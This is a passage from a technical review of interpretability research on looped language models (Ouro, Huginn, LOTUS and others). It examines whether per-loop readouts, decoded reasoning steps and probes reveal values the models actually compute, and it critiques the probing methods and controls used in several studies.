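In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, the top token after loop 1 was already final for 76–89% of the answer tokens. In LoopUS, this share was only 33% after one loop but 96% after two. Only Huginn changed gradually, starting at 33% after loop 1 and reaching 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. Later loops still affected the predicted probabilities in Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, where 73–88% of the total change came after the top token was final, mostly widening its lead.

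These figures are for individual tokens, and deciding a token is a weaker result than deciding the answer to a problem. Many tokens in a written solution follow almost automatically from the text before them, but the token after "3 × 4 + 5 =" requires a calculation. A model could therefore decide nine tokens in ten in its first loop and still need all its loops for the one that requires the calculation.

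The top prediction changed about as often on hard problems as on easy ones, with a difference of less than 0.08 changes per token between the easiest and hardest of five levels of competition mathematics. Wang and Reid, by contrast, had found that harder questions settle later. In their example, the prediction for 47 + 38 was "eighty" from loop 2 but did not fully settle until loop 4. Their evidence comes from a few chosen prompts, whereas Olszowiec and colleagues average over many routine tokens, which could hide such an effect. In plain arithmetic, Huginn's top prediction did change more often as the numbers grew, from 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit numbers.

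Further loops can also make predictions worse. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, two more than in training, and measured how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt, where the right answer is known. The base models did best at loop 3 or 4, and the Thinking versions usually did best at loop 1 or 2. Over the six loops, the smaller Thinking model's predictions changed from right to wrong on 9.1% of the tokens and from wrong to right on 7.0%. The test measured how well the models predict given text rather than how well they solve problems.

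### Why late loops agree

If a looped model approaches a fixed point, its late loops will give the same answer regardless of what reasoning the model has done. Suppose each loop at least halves the distance between the state and a fixed point h*. After ten loops, the distance is less than a thousandth of its initial value, so further loops hardly move the state and the output layer receives nearly the same vector each time. Once the remaining movement is too small to close the gap between the scores of the top token and the runner-up, the answer can't change again.

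This argument holds even if the answer is wrong or the model hasn't worked it out. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, most of the untrained networks that re-read the input also converge, so their late loops would agree almost perfectly.

The same paper followed four trained models for 128 loops on 256 grade-school word problems. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Meta's Llama retrofitted with loops all converged quickly. Each layer within the block approached its own fixed point, so the state eventually followed the same cycle in every loop. The layers still changed the state, but each loop ended where the previous one had. Attention patterns also settled, and the paper proves that a layer's attention pattern barely changes between loops when its input barely changes.

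The smaller Ouro was the exception and kept drifting. Olszowiec and colleagues found the same by another measure. They call a token settled if the last changes to its state are less than a quarter the size of the early ones. About 98–100% of tokens settled in the re-read loops and LoopUS, compared with 93–96% in the larger Ouro and only 10–19% in the smaller one. The Quora experiment used the smaller Ouro, so the fixed-point explanation for that model's late agreement looks doubtful, at least if it means that the whole state converges.

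Luo and Yu show that the predicted answer can stay the same from loop to loop while the model's state keeps changing. If option A leads option B by g, A stays ahead after a further update as long as B's score gains less than g relative to A's. For example, suppose four options, starting with A, have scores of 4, 3, 0 and −1, and the next loops add 5, 5, 8 and 5. Every score changes by more than A's original lead of 1, but the new scores are 9, 8, 8 and 4, so A is still the answer. The second and fourth options gained only as much as A did, and the third gained 3 more than A but started 4 behind.

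Such cases are common. Luo and Yu compared tests for whether an intermediate answer would stay the same until the end of the run. After discounting shifts common to all options, they considered which options gained and how far behind those options were. Answers then passed the test earlier, by an average of 22–34% of the run in Huginn and Ouro. The calculation needs the completed run, so it explains stability after the fact and can't be used to decide when to stop the model.

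A constant lean towards one answer could also produce the agreement after loop 4. Two unrelated labellers who each say "no" 99% of the time agree on 98% of pairs. So the near-perfect agreement could mean that the model has settled on its judgements, that it is still changing in ways that don't affect the ranking, or that it has started giving nearly everything the same label.

### Recovery from noise

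Convergence is also related to how a model responds to noise in its state. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the state at the start of the loops, only at the last position of the prompt. They scaled the noise to the state, so at a noise level of 4 the noise vector was four times as long as the state vector. For each of 100 prompts per dataset, they compared the answer without noise to three answers at each noise level.

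The noise barely affected the re-read loops. Even at a noise level of 50, they gave broken answers and refusals about as often as without noise, although the wording of their answers changed. This is expected from their design, since they start from a random state anyway and the noise doesn't alter the prompt they re-read.

The carry loops were much more sensitive to noise. Ouro's answers stayed intact at noise levels up to 1. At 2, the smaller Ouro still wrote fluent text but refused only 25% of harmful requests, down from 73%. Of the 73 answers that changed from refusing to not refusing, only 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it and 25 began a chain of reasoning that never reached an answer. At a noise level of 4, every carry loop wrote either broken text or fluent text about something else.

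Olszowiec and colleagues call this "prompt amnesia" and attribute it to the noise erasing the prompt from the only place the model stores it. That explanation seems incomplete, because the noise is added only at the last position, and the model could still use attention to retrieve the earlier words of the prompt. The noise may have erased the information at the last position that attention uses to find those words.

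Neither result is strong evidence for or against faithfulness. Huginn recovers by using the backup route through the input, and Ouro's collapse shows only that its answer depends on the starting state as a whole, not that it depends on a particular intermediate value.

### What a readout leaves out

The per-loop counts all assume that the readout fairly summarizes the state. In Ouro, this assumption holds best where the model was trained to make it true. Wang and Reid found that reading out the state one layer before the end of the last loop gave the final top token only 71% of the time. In loops 1 to 3, a lens aimed at the model's final state produced only punctuation. From loop 2 onwards, lenses aimed at the end of each loop produced meaningful words from the same states. An experimenter with only the first lens would have concluded that the early loops contained nothing meaningful.

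The scoring method also matters. When Luo and Yu scored the full text of each option instead of its label, Huginn got 49% of ARC-Challenge questions right, compared with 21% by label. The comparison is rough because the 49% comes from a separate set of 32 questions. Still, many of the answer changes in the table may reflect Huginn's poor handling of option labels more than its knowledge of the science.

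Most current models normalise a state before the output layer, which removes its length and keeps its direction, so information stored in the length can't reach the readout. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (300, 400) give the same prediction. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, call this the readout blind spot. When they multiplied the final state of the smaller published Ouro model by factors from 0.1 to 10, the model's prediction loss hardly changed.

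The state's length can affect later loops even when it doesn't affect the readout. In many designs each loop adds an update to the state, and the longer the state, the less a given update changes its direction. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a state of length 5 by about 11 degrees, but a state of length 500 by only about 0.1 degrees. Sharma and Vu trained models of 44 and 129 million parameters with a loss at every loop but no normalisation between loops. The average length of the final state reached about 39,000 and 56,000, respectively. When they made the readout depend on the length, the average stayed below 100.

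In the models whose hidden-state vectors were very long, extra loops stopped helping. For the 44-million-parameter model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four. Predictions from different loops would agree almost completely, but only because the state had become too long for an update to change its direction much. Published Ouro models normalise between loops, which should prevent this runaway growth. The state's length also held little useful information in these experiments, since resetting it to its value after loop 1 barely changed the loss.

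Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a 30-million-parameter looped model trained on 2,000 invented facts, with questions that chain up to ten of them. The answer typically became the top prediction at loop 1 for one-step questions and at loop 4 for ten-step ones. It emerged abruptly in the readout. In the loop where it became the top prediction, the gap between the top two tokens typically changed by 5.8 to 8.0 logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), many times more than in other loops.

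The intermediate facts never became the top prediction in any loop. Before the jump, the readout put some other token slightly ahead of the answer. An agreement count would record the jump as a change of answer, although the earlier token was probably never an answer the model had worked out. The state kept moving after the jump, but about 96% of each step (by squared length) only changed the vector's length, which does not affect the readout. Lam-Muir first took a dip in the state's speed as a sign that the model was settling on its answer, but withdrew the claim when controls for the vector's length removed the dip.

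The experiment tested one small model on one artificial task, and the intermediate facts may be missing because of a limit of the output layer, as the missing hops were in *Inside the Loop*. Lam-Muir did not intervene on the states, so the experiment can't show whether the model used the facts in order, in some other way, or not at all.

A looped model's answers can improve with more loops while its hidden states become harder to read, so the answers alone can be misleading about the states. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) asked Ouro models to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and whether answers to other questions were safe, and trained linear probes to make the same judgements from the hidden states. As the number of loops grew from one to eight, the models' stated judgements generally became more accurate, while the probes slowly became less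 accurate. The probes read only one layer, at 80% of the block's depth, so the information may have moved elsewhere or taken a form that a linear probe can't use.

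## Whether the decoded steps match the correct steps

A readout that settles on 17 for 3 × 4 + 5 doesn't show whether the model computed the intermediate result, 12. To look for such results, researchers compare the decoded states with a worked solution. The step accuracy they measure depends heavily on choices they make before decoding.

### Scoring a step

Researchers first need a reference chain, the list of steps that will count as correct. They often take it from GSM8K-Aug, which expands the GSM8K training set to about 385,000 problems and gives each one a chain of short equations. But many problems have more than one good chain. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) discusses a problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The reference chain counts nine sprints and multiplies by 60 to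 get 540 metres. A model could also correctly work out 180 metres per session and multiply by three, but it would get no credit for the 180. Reference chains can also be incomplete. In another of the paper's problems, the chain stops at 12 although the answer is 18.

One remedy is to accept any of several valid chains. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) did this for Coconut and CODI in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* and found a complete chain for 65–93% of right answers and 24–36% of wrong ones.

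Researchers also have to decide where each step should appear. *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning* (2025) trains each loop to predict one step of the written reasoning, so the second step belongs to the second loop. Fan and colleagues instead assign steps to positions in the sequence. Strict alignment of either kind can miss correct steps. In another example from their paper, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses three and then four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The reference chain is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. Their model's readout began with 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. Every equation is right, but the extra one moves the others back a place, so neither reference step is in its assigned position. Accepting a value at any position solves this problem but makes chance matches more likely.

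The usual scores compare the readout with the gold token, which is the token at that position in the reference chain. Top-1 accuracy measures how often the readout ranks the gold token first in the whole vocabulary, and top-5 accuracy measures how often it ranks it among the first five. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln p, where p is the probability the readout gives the gold token, so lower is better. For example, if the gold token is 12 and the readout gives 12 a probability of 0.30 and 13 a probability of 0.35, the readout fails on top-1, passes on top-5 and has an NLL of 1.20. A uniform guess over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would have an NLL of 11.8.

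### Right steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

Combining the steps with the final answer gives four cases, each with a natural reading and at least one alternative.

| Decoded steps | Answer | Natural reading | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model used the steps | It computed them but got the answer another way |
| Right | Wrong | It found the parts and combined them badly | The answer came from a different, faulty process |
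| Wrong | Right | It recalled the answer or took a shortcut | It used a valid chain that the reference lacks, or the readout missed the steps |
| Wrong | Wrong | The faulty step caused the faulty answer | The readout was noise, and the error lay elsewhere |

Models A and B from the earlier example both belong in the first row, although only A uses its 12. A model is also more likely to get both the steps and the answer right on easy problems, so correct steps and correct answers would tend to occur together even in a model that never used its steps.

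One problem in Fan and colleagues' paper asks how long Carla takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute if, 40% of the way through, a forced restart takes 20 minutes and she has to start the download over. The readouts contained most of the correct intermediate values, including 80 and 40, but the model answered 180 minutes instead of 160. Conversely, in *Inside the Loop*, one model with 16 loops answered eight-hop questions correctly although probes never recovered hops 2 to 7.

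### Huginn on one-digit arithmetic

Huginn's training scored only the prediction after the last loop, so any readable steps in its states would have developed without supervision. Lu and colleagues looked for such steps using 2,000 arithmetic questions about three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. To keep Huginn from writing out its reasoning, they instructed it to return only the answer and showed it four examples that did the same. Huginn answered 19% of the questions correctly.

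Lu and colleagues ran 16 loops and decoded the state after every layer with the logit lens and the coda lens. With the logit lens, many of the top five tokens were numbers after each of the loop's first three layers, but almost none were after the fourth. With the coda lens, nearly all were numbers after the fourth layer and almost none were after the first two. They chose the third layer for the logit lens and the fourth for the coda lens, where the decoded tokens best matched the final prediction.

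For the main test, Lu and colleagues kept 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If Huginn worked through 2 × 3 + 1 in order, the 6 should approach the top of the vocabulary rankings first and the 7 some loops later. Instead, both rose quickly in the early loops, with the final result ahead. Around loop 6, the intermediate result overtook the final one in most examples, which might mean that Huginn was re-evaluating its answer using the intermediate result. Lu and colleagues left that possibility for later work and concluded that there was little evidence of a latent chain of thought.

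Even this weak trace may have nothing to do with multiplication. The control token was the word "the", and in an arithmetic problem digits in general would be expected to rank higher than that. In one example, the top five tokens after the last loop were 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. The intermediate result might have risen in the ranking only because it was a digit, so a digit with no role in the question would have been a better control.

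More loops didn't help much either. On GSM8K without written reasoning, Huginn's accuracy rose from 3.11% with four loops to 4.93% with 32, a gain of about 24 questions out of 1,319. It then stayed flat up to 256 loops. With written reasoning and 64 loops, it reached 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under lenient marking. Because Huginn fails about 95% of the problems without written reasoning, there are few successful latent chains to find, so the result is weak evidence about looped models that can solve such problems without writing out the steps.

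The failure to find steps also depends on the tools. *Inside the Loop* points out that Lu and colleagues trained no probes. In the paper's own small models, probes often recovered hops that the logit lens missed. The paper also suggests that Huginn's training makes it less likely to perform a given step at a fixed loop, because the training varies the number of loops and sends gradients back through only the last eight. Using their Jacobian lens, Wang and Reid found that a concept Huginn computes by the second or third loop stays readable through the last of the sixteen loops.

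### LOTUS

Fan and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained a looped model on the steps themselves. Their model, LOTUS, starts from an ordinary language model, which in the main experiments is Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They insert 150 latent tokens between the question and the answer, divided into six groups of 25 called latent blocks. Each latent block is for one step of the reference chain, in order. Six blocks are enough for 99% of the problems.

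The model processes the question once and stores the result in a cache, C. It then runs all its layers over the 150 latent tokens again and again:

h(t) = f(E + h(t−1) | C)

Here f is the whole language model, E holds the learned starting vectors of the latent tokens, and h(t) holds their states after loop t. Each loop updates all 150 positions in parallel and can attend to the question. After six loops, the model places the final states after the question and writes the answer one token at a time, without ever turning the latent tokens into text.

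Training combines two losses. The step loss passes each final latent state through the model's own output layer and penalises it for giving the gold token a low probability:

L_step = −(1/N) Σ ln p(T(i,j) | question)

T(i,j) is token j of step i, and N is the number of tokens in the chain. For example, the seventh latent token in the second block is trained to predict the seventh token of the second step. L_ans is the usual loss on the answer's tokens, given the question and the latent states. The total loss is L_ans + 0.05 L_step. Training starts from a model that already writes out its reasoning. Each epoch replaces one more written step with a latent block and adds a loop, until there are six latent blocks and six loops.

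LOTUS solved 70.0% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 71.5% for the same base model when it wrote out its reasoning, 60.8% for CODI and 38.3% for a version that answered at once. Its reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for written-out reasoning. Unlike Huginn, LOTUS depends heavily on its loops. It solved 22.7% of the problems when stopped after one loop, 55.0% after three and 68.7% after five. A separate model that had only two loops throughout training solved 14.6%, far below the version that answered at once, so too few loops evidently harmed training itself. The dependence on loops may therefore not all come from sequential reasoning.

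### What the readouts recovered

Fan and colleagues decoded the final latent states for all 1,319 test problems. They did the same for models trained with only one of the two losses, and for a variant that replaces the direct step loss with a separate decoder. This decoder is a full-size copy of the language model that generates the matching step from a latent block. It is used only in training and in these readout tests, not when the model answers.

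| Training | Readout | Gold token first | Gold token in top five | NLL | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses (LOTUS) | Output layer | 70.9% | 85.8% | 3.07 | 70.0% |
| Answer loss only | Output layer | 9.4% | 26.5% | 5.97 | 63.3% |
| Step loss only | Output layer | 9.1% | 17.1% | 9.29 | not given |
| Separate decoder | Decoder's output layer alone | 12.4% | 25.8% | 9.02 | 69.9% |
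| Separate decoder | Whole decoder | 64.5% | 76.7% | 6.39 | 69.9% |

LOTUS had never seen these problems and received only the question, so to reach 70.9% it must have computed many of the intermediate values itself. If the readout is fairly sure of the tokens it gets right, the other 29% must have an average NLL of about 10, not much better than a uniform guess. So when the readout misses a reference token, it tends to give that token almost no probability. Some of these misses are probably like the Janet's eggs example, where the model follows another valid chain or puts a step one block late.

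The two versions with a separate decoder in the table are the same model, whose step accuracy is 12.4% or 64.5% depending on the readout. Accuracy rose to 84.3% when the decoder also received the correct preceding tokens, but a language model given "9 × 60 =" can do the multiplication itself. Even without those tokens, a decoder with 3 billion parameters may work out part of a step that the latent state doesn't fully encode.

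The model trained with only the step loss did worst, even though that loss targets exactly what the readout measures. Fan and colleagues explain that the step loss treats each position separately, while the answer loss trains the positions to fit together. But adding an answer loss can't lower the minimum step loss that the model could reach without it. Either training stopped short of that minimum or what the model learned did not carry over to new problems, and the comparison doesn't show which. This result is therefore poor evidence that readable steps need an answer loss.

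### From tokens to chains

LOTUS's step accuracy of 70.9% is the share of step tokens that are correct, so it doesn't determine how many problems have a fully correct chain. For 100 chains of two steps each, with seven tokens per step, this score means about 993 correct tokens out of 1,400. If the errors all fall in the same chains, about 70 chains are fully correct. If every chain contains a few errors, none are. If each token is right or wrong independently, the share of fully correct chains is 0.709 to the power of 14, or under 1%.

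The tokens also differ in difficulty. In the dataset's format, James's first step has an opening bracket, 3, ×, 3, =, 9 and a closing bracket. Only the 9 requires a calculation, so a readout that got every result wrong could still get six of the seven tokens right on such a step. The 3s come from the question, and *Copied, Mixed or Computed? (2026)* examines how such values can be mistaken for computed ones.

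Top-5 accuracy is even weaker evidence about whole chains. Five candidates at each of 14 positions allow about six billion sequences, most of them nonsense. Even the top candidates at each position may come from different chains. For James, "3 × 3 = 9" and "3 × 60 = 180" are both good first steps, but a readout that chooses each token separately could produce "3 × 60 = 9", in which every token comes from a valid chain. Fan and colleagues accept this limit of the step loss because LOTUS never has to write the chain. They rely on the latent states, which the model computes jointly, to keep the steps consistent, but the readout scores don't test that consistency.

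### Chains that were not in training

LOTUS might have learned to reproduce a particular style of reference chain without representing the problem more broadly. To test this, Fan and colleagues looked for numbers from valid chains that LOTUS had not been trained on. They took alternative solutions written by a larger Llama model, kept those with correct answers, and excluded any number that also appeared in the question, the answer or the training chain. This left 341 questions, all from the training set, with 974 numbers found only in the alternative chains.

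One question concerns a bus driver who drives two hours a day, at 12 km/h for three days and 9 km/h for two. The training chain first calculates the total hours at each speed, 6 and 4. The alternative first calculates the daily distances, 24 and 18 km. Both give 108 km. In the LOTUS readout, 24 had a probability of 0.77 at one position and 18 had a probability of 0.14 at another.

Across all questions, 15.3% of the alternative numbers ranked first in at least one latent position, and 64.0% ranked in the top five in at least one. At each number's best position, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.07 for numbers from the training chains, 4.28 for numbers from the alternatives and 8.16 for random numbers from other problems. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 93%, 1.4% and 0.03%.

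So the alternative numbers stand out clearly from the random ones, and LOTUS does more than replay memorised chains. The 64.0% is harder to judge, because a number can enter the top five at any of 150 positions and Fan and colleagues give no matching rate for the random numbers. The random numbers are also a weak control, because most have no connection to the question. The 24, by contrast, is the product of 2 and 12, two numbers in the bus problem. A stricter control would use products that don't help solve the problem, such as 5 × 12 = 60, to test whether LOTUS favours useful intermediate values or any simple combination of the numbers in the question.

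If the alternative numbers reflect a second solution, they make it harder to say how the model reached its answer. The readout for the bus problem contains values from two ways of reaching 108. One or both may have contributed to the answer, and step accuracy would be the same in either case.

### How much of the match training built in

The step loss trains the final states to predict the gold tokens through the output layer, and the readout measures how well they do so through the same layer. High scores on new problems therefore show that the training worked, but not that looped models naturally reason in readable steps.

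The model without the step loss solved 63.3% of the problems, only 6.7 points fewer than LOTUS, but its top-1 step accuracy was 61.5 points lower. It therefore kept most of the ability to answer without producing readable steps. It may still compute the same values in a form that the output layer can't express, and a probe might find them. But anyone who judged it by its readout would put most of its right answers in the "wrong steps, right answer" row of the table.

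Other looped models have no steps to match. In *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refine 64 latent tokens towards a compressed summary of the whole written reasoning, without assigning any vector to a particular step. It averaged 63.6% on four coding tests, while the same base model scored 63.2% when it wrote out its reasoning. A version that answered directly scored 62.7%, so these tests barely needed the reasoning. Still, the result gives developers little reason to expect that a model needs readable latent states to perform well.

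LOTUS also generates its answer from the latent states, not from the decoded text. Fan and colleagues call the readouts diagnostic projections and note that the answer can be correct even when a readout is noisy. The states as a whole clearly matter, since cutting each latent block from 25 tokens to one, without retraining, lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 51.4%. But this cut removes everything the deleted vectors held, and the readable token is a small part of that.

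In the problem about James's sprints, the readout of the first latent block begins with 3 × 60 = 180, but the same block also contains 540, the final answer. The model could copy the 540 when it answers and ignore the 180. The 180 may have helped to produce the 540 in an earlier loop, or the model may have reached 540 some other way and filled in the 180 because the step loss rewarded it. A readout taken after the last loop can't show which value came first. An experimenter could test whether the answer depends on the 180 by changing it to 200 partway through the loops and checking whether the answer changes from 540 to 600.

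## Whether a readable value was computed or copied from the question

A value decoded from a hidden state may not be one the model computed. If the state holds copies of the 3 and the 4 in 3 × 4 + 5, a probe trained to predict the product may get 12 from those copies, even though the model hasn't multiplied them. A probe can also miss a value that the state holds. The independent researcher Aur Shalev Merin demonstrates both problems in Ouro and in ordinary models in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, and proposes a series of tests for telling a computed value from a copied one.

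### What a probe's accuracy means

A probe can recover a value that the model doesn't use, as with Model B's 12. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this limit to training the probe separately from the model, on recorded states.

Some of the accuracy may come from the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them. The gap between the two accuracies is called selectivity. A probe that scores 87% on the real labels and 80% on random ones has a selectivity of only 7 points. Linear probes tend to be more selective than flexible ones, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that a flexible probe can learn a mapping that the model doesn't implement.

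Even a selective probe can find information that the model doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Yet a probe could tell the tense of new sentences from one model's states 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the same type of model was trained on mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was almost identical, at 82.9%. Much of this information came from the models' pre-trained word vectors. When the vectors started out random, the probe's accuracy on that type of model fell to about 61%.

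In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the states of the language model BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much that property mattered to the predictions. A model can also fail to use a readable value that it needs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the correct value on 73.9% of the trials where the model had given the wrong one.

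### A copied digit that standard probes miss

A failed probe is ambiguous too, even when the value is just a digit copied from the question. Shalev Merin tested this with minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. For example, a word problem that begins "Maya has 30 stickers" would belong to a family of ten versions, one for each number from 30 to 39. Any difference between their later states must come from that one digit. The experiment used 137 families built from 77 questions, and the probe had to recover the digit from the state at the last token before the answer.

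A standard probe classifies the model's state on one prompt at a time. The minimal-pair probe is the same classifier, applied after subtracting the family's average from each state. The table gives both probes' accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from their training data, across the layers or loops tested. Guessing would score 10%. The last column gives the best result for a standard probe trained on many more questions (5,249 for the two smaller models and 45,249 for the two larger ones).

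| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | One prompt at a time, more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | 92–97% | 15–23% | 36% |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion | 72–92% | 14–17% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 75–98% | 12–14% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 58–99% | 13–27% | 52% |

The Qwen models are ordinary transformers, so the problem isn't specific to looping. The digit is hard to find because it changes the state very little. In the smaller Ouro, the spread among the ten versions of a question is only 5–7% of the spread between different questions. Suppose one number in the state is around 40 for one question and 75 for another, and changing the digit moves it by 2. From a value of 42 alone, a probe can't separate the digit's effect from the question's. Subtracting the average over a question's ten versions removes the part that comes from the question.

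Minimal pairs can show that a digit is present, but they can't be used to decode it from a new prompt alone, because the method needs at least one other version of the same question. The gap between the two probes also depends on how much the prompts vary. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", a standard probe recovered the digits of both numbers 96–100% of the time. This gap therefore doesn't by itself explain why the search for intermediate results in Huginn failed, because that search used bare arithmetic.

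Ouro's states also encode digits that are irrelevant to its answer. Shalev Merin added the sentence "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches" and varied the number. The minimal-pair probe recovered the digit 96–100% of the time, and when the sentence described the benches' colour, the probe recovered the colour 99–100% of the time. Yet changing the irrelevant number changed the first token of Ouro's answer in at most 2.6% of families. Every input that the experiment varied could be recovered from the state where the answer begins, so a probe that seems to find a computed value there may be deriving it from the inputs.

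### Five tests for a computed value

The protocol varies two digits, a and b, and keeps everything else in the problem fixed. The value being tested is usually their sum or difference modulo 5, the remainder after division by 5. For a = 3 and b = 4, a + b gives 2 and a − b gives 4.

The protocol first checks whether a probe is more accurate than it could be with only copies of the input digits. A linear probe can predict a sum better than chance even if the model has not added anything. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, their sum modulo 2 is 0, 1, 1 or 0 for the four possible pairs, and a linear probe given only copies of a and b can get three of the four right. An accuracy of 75% would therefore not show that the model had added them. Shalev Merin trains the same probe on encodings of the input digits alone, calls its accuracy the copy ceiling, and counts only the accuracy above it.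 The idea follows *Conditional probing* (2021), which measures what a state adds to a baseline that the probe already has.

An excess over the ceiling means that the model has combined the digits, but the combination may be a generic mixture from which a probe could read a + b and a − b equally well. The next test therefore pairs each family of problems with another that differs only in whether b must be added or subtracted. The analysis first removes the variance that copies of the inputs explain. It then groups the states by a + b, measures how much of the remaining variance lies between the groups, and does the same for a − b.

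Let D₊ be the share for a + b minus the share for a − b on addition problems, and D₋ the share for a − b minus the share for a + b on subtraction problems. Their average,

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2,

measures how far the state follows the operation. Let N be the average share of whichever value each problem needs. The table shows two invented states.

| State | a + b, addition | a − b, addition | a + b, subtraction | a − b, subtraction | I | I/N |
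|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic mixture | 5% | 8% | 5% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the operation | 9% | 5% | 4% | 11% | 5.5 points | 0.55 |

The mixture favours differences on both kinds of problem, so D₊ is −3 points and D₋ is +3 points, and the preference cancels out. In the other state, the needed value explains more on both kinds of problem.

Real mixtures might give a small positive I by chance, so the protocol sets a minimum for the ratio I/N. Shalev Merin built 420 sets of synthetic states containing copies of the inputs and various generic mixtures, but no term for a + b or a − b. The largest ratio among them was 0.19, and the minimum is 1.5 times that, rounded up to 0.30.

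The protocol also ranks the candidate against every other combination of the inputs, but the ranking doesn't affect the verdict. In one set of problems whose answer was a + b − c, the candidate a + b ranked first among the 30 combinations other than the answer. In another set, it ranked second to a − c, which is a step on a different route to the same answer.

The final test, the clamp, checks whether the model uses the value. It finds the directions in the state that distinguish different values of a + b, and replaces only that part of the state with the matching part from a partner problem. If h and h′ are the two states and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the new state is

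h + UUᵀ(h′ − h).

The experimenter then checks whether the model gives the answer that the partner's value implies. The experimenter also repeats the replacement in random directions as a baseline, and replaces the whole state to measure how large an effect is possible. The value counts as used if its clamp beats the random one by at least 10 percentage points, and as unused if the gain is clearly below 2 points. In the later versions, the experimenter also removes from U any directions that encode the copied digits, because otherwise the clamp might change the answer by swapping an input.

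Comparing a clamp with a whole-state replacement also guards against an illusion that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes. Suppose one unit in a network varies between prompts but doesn't affect the output, while another would affect the output but never varies. A patch along a direction that combines the two can use the first unit's variation to switch on the second, producing an effect that the network never produces on its own. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a case in which patching one such direction reduced a language model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole component increased it by 8%.

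### Checks on known cases

To check that the test could give a positive result, Shalev Merin ran it on problems where the right verdict was known. The problems had the form "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", and Qwen2.5-7B had to write B and then A. Clamping B's directions one token before the model wrote B made it write the partner's value in 61% of pairs, compared with none for random directions. Clamping the written B changed A, four tokens later, in 81% of pairs.

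The first version of the operation test failed this check. It compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance, and it didn't classify B as computed even though the model was about to write it. At that point a probe could recover random functions of the two digits with 99–100% accuracy, so its accuracy on the correct sum couldn't be much higher. The version based on variance passed on new problems in Qwen2.5-7B and in a second model, Mistral-7B, with ratios of 0.65 and 0.48. It also gave no false positives on 420 new sets of synthetic states.

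The study used two-hop questions of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" to test a value that the model uses but never writes. If X is Lyon, the model must use the country, France, to answer Paris. Across 1,038 cities, clamping the country's directions at the city's last token to another country's values changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of pairs, nearly as often as replacing the whole state there (85%).

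At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country 92–100% of the time from layer 12 onwards. Yet the clamp, which covered layers 8 to 16, changed none of the answers there, and neither did replacing the whole state. This is strong evidence that a probe can read a value where the model isn't using it. It is an easy test for the clamp, though, because the clamp could have changed answers at that token only through the kind of illusion described above.

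A positive result on the operation test is evidence that a value is present, but only the clamp tests whether the model uses it. In all five small transformers trained from scratch, the clamp found an unwritten value at the position where the model used it, eight tokens before the answer. The operation test was positive there, but also at every other position tested, including places where the value was readable but unused. It also gave one false positive in 270 new sets of synthetic states.

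### A faint intermediate value in Ouro

Ouro's accuracy alone can't show whether its loops compute intermediate values. When the smaller Ouro model answered GSM8K problems directly, it got 6.5% right after one loop, 20% after two and 23% after four. But the second loop also accounts for most of the gain on tests that involve no arithmetic.

Shalev Merin gave Ouro word problems with an unwritten intermediate value. In one, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, so the intermediate value is 60 and the answer is 47. In the subtraction versions, a friend takes stickers from her instead. Shalev Merin fed in the answer's first digit, 4, and examined the state from which Ouro predicts the second digit, 7.

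After the analysis removed copies of the inputs and the answer's last digit, a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variance on addition problems and a − b explained 0.4%. On subtraction problems, a + b explained 0.1% and a − b explained 0.8%. So D₊ is 0.2 points, D₋ is 0.7, I is 0.45 and N is 0.7, which gives a ratio of about 0.64 (0.63 from the unrounded figures), well above the minimum of 0.30. The ratio was still 0.57 after the analysis also removed the carry and borrow, which affect the digit that the study fed in. But the lead of a + b on addition problems then shrank to 0.1 points, so the result is narrow.

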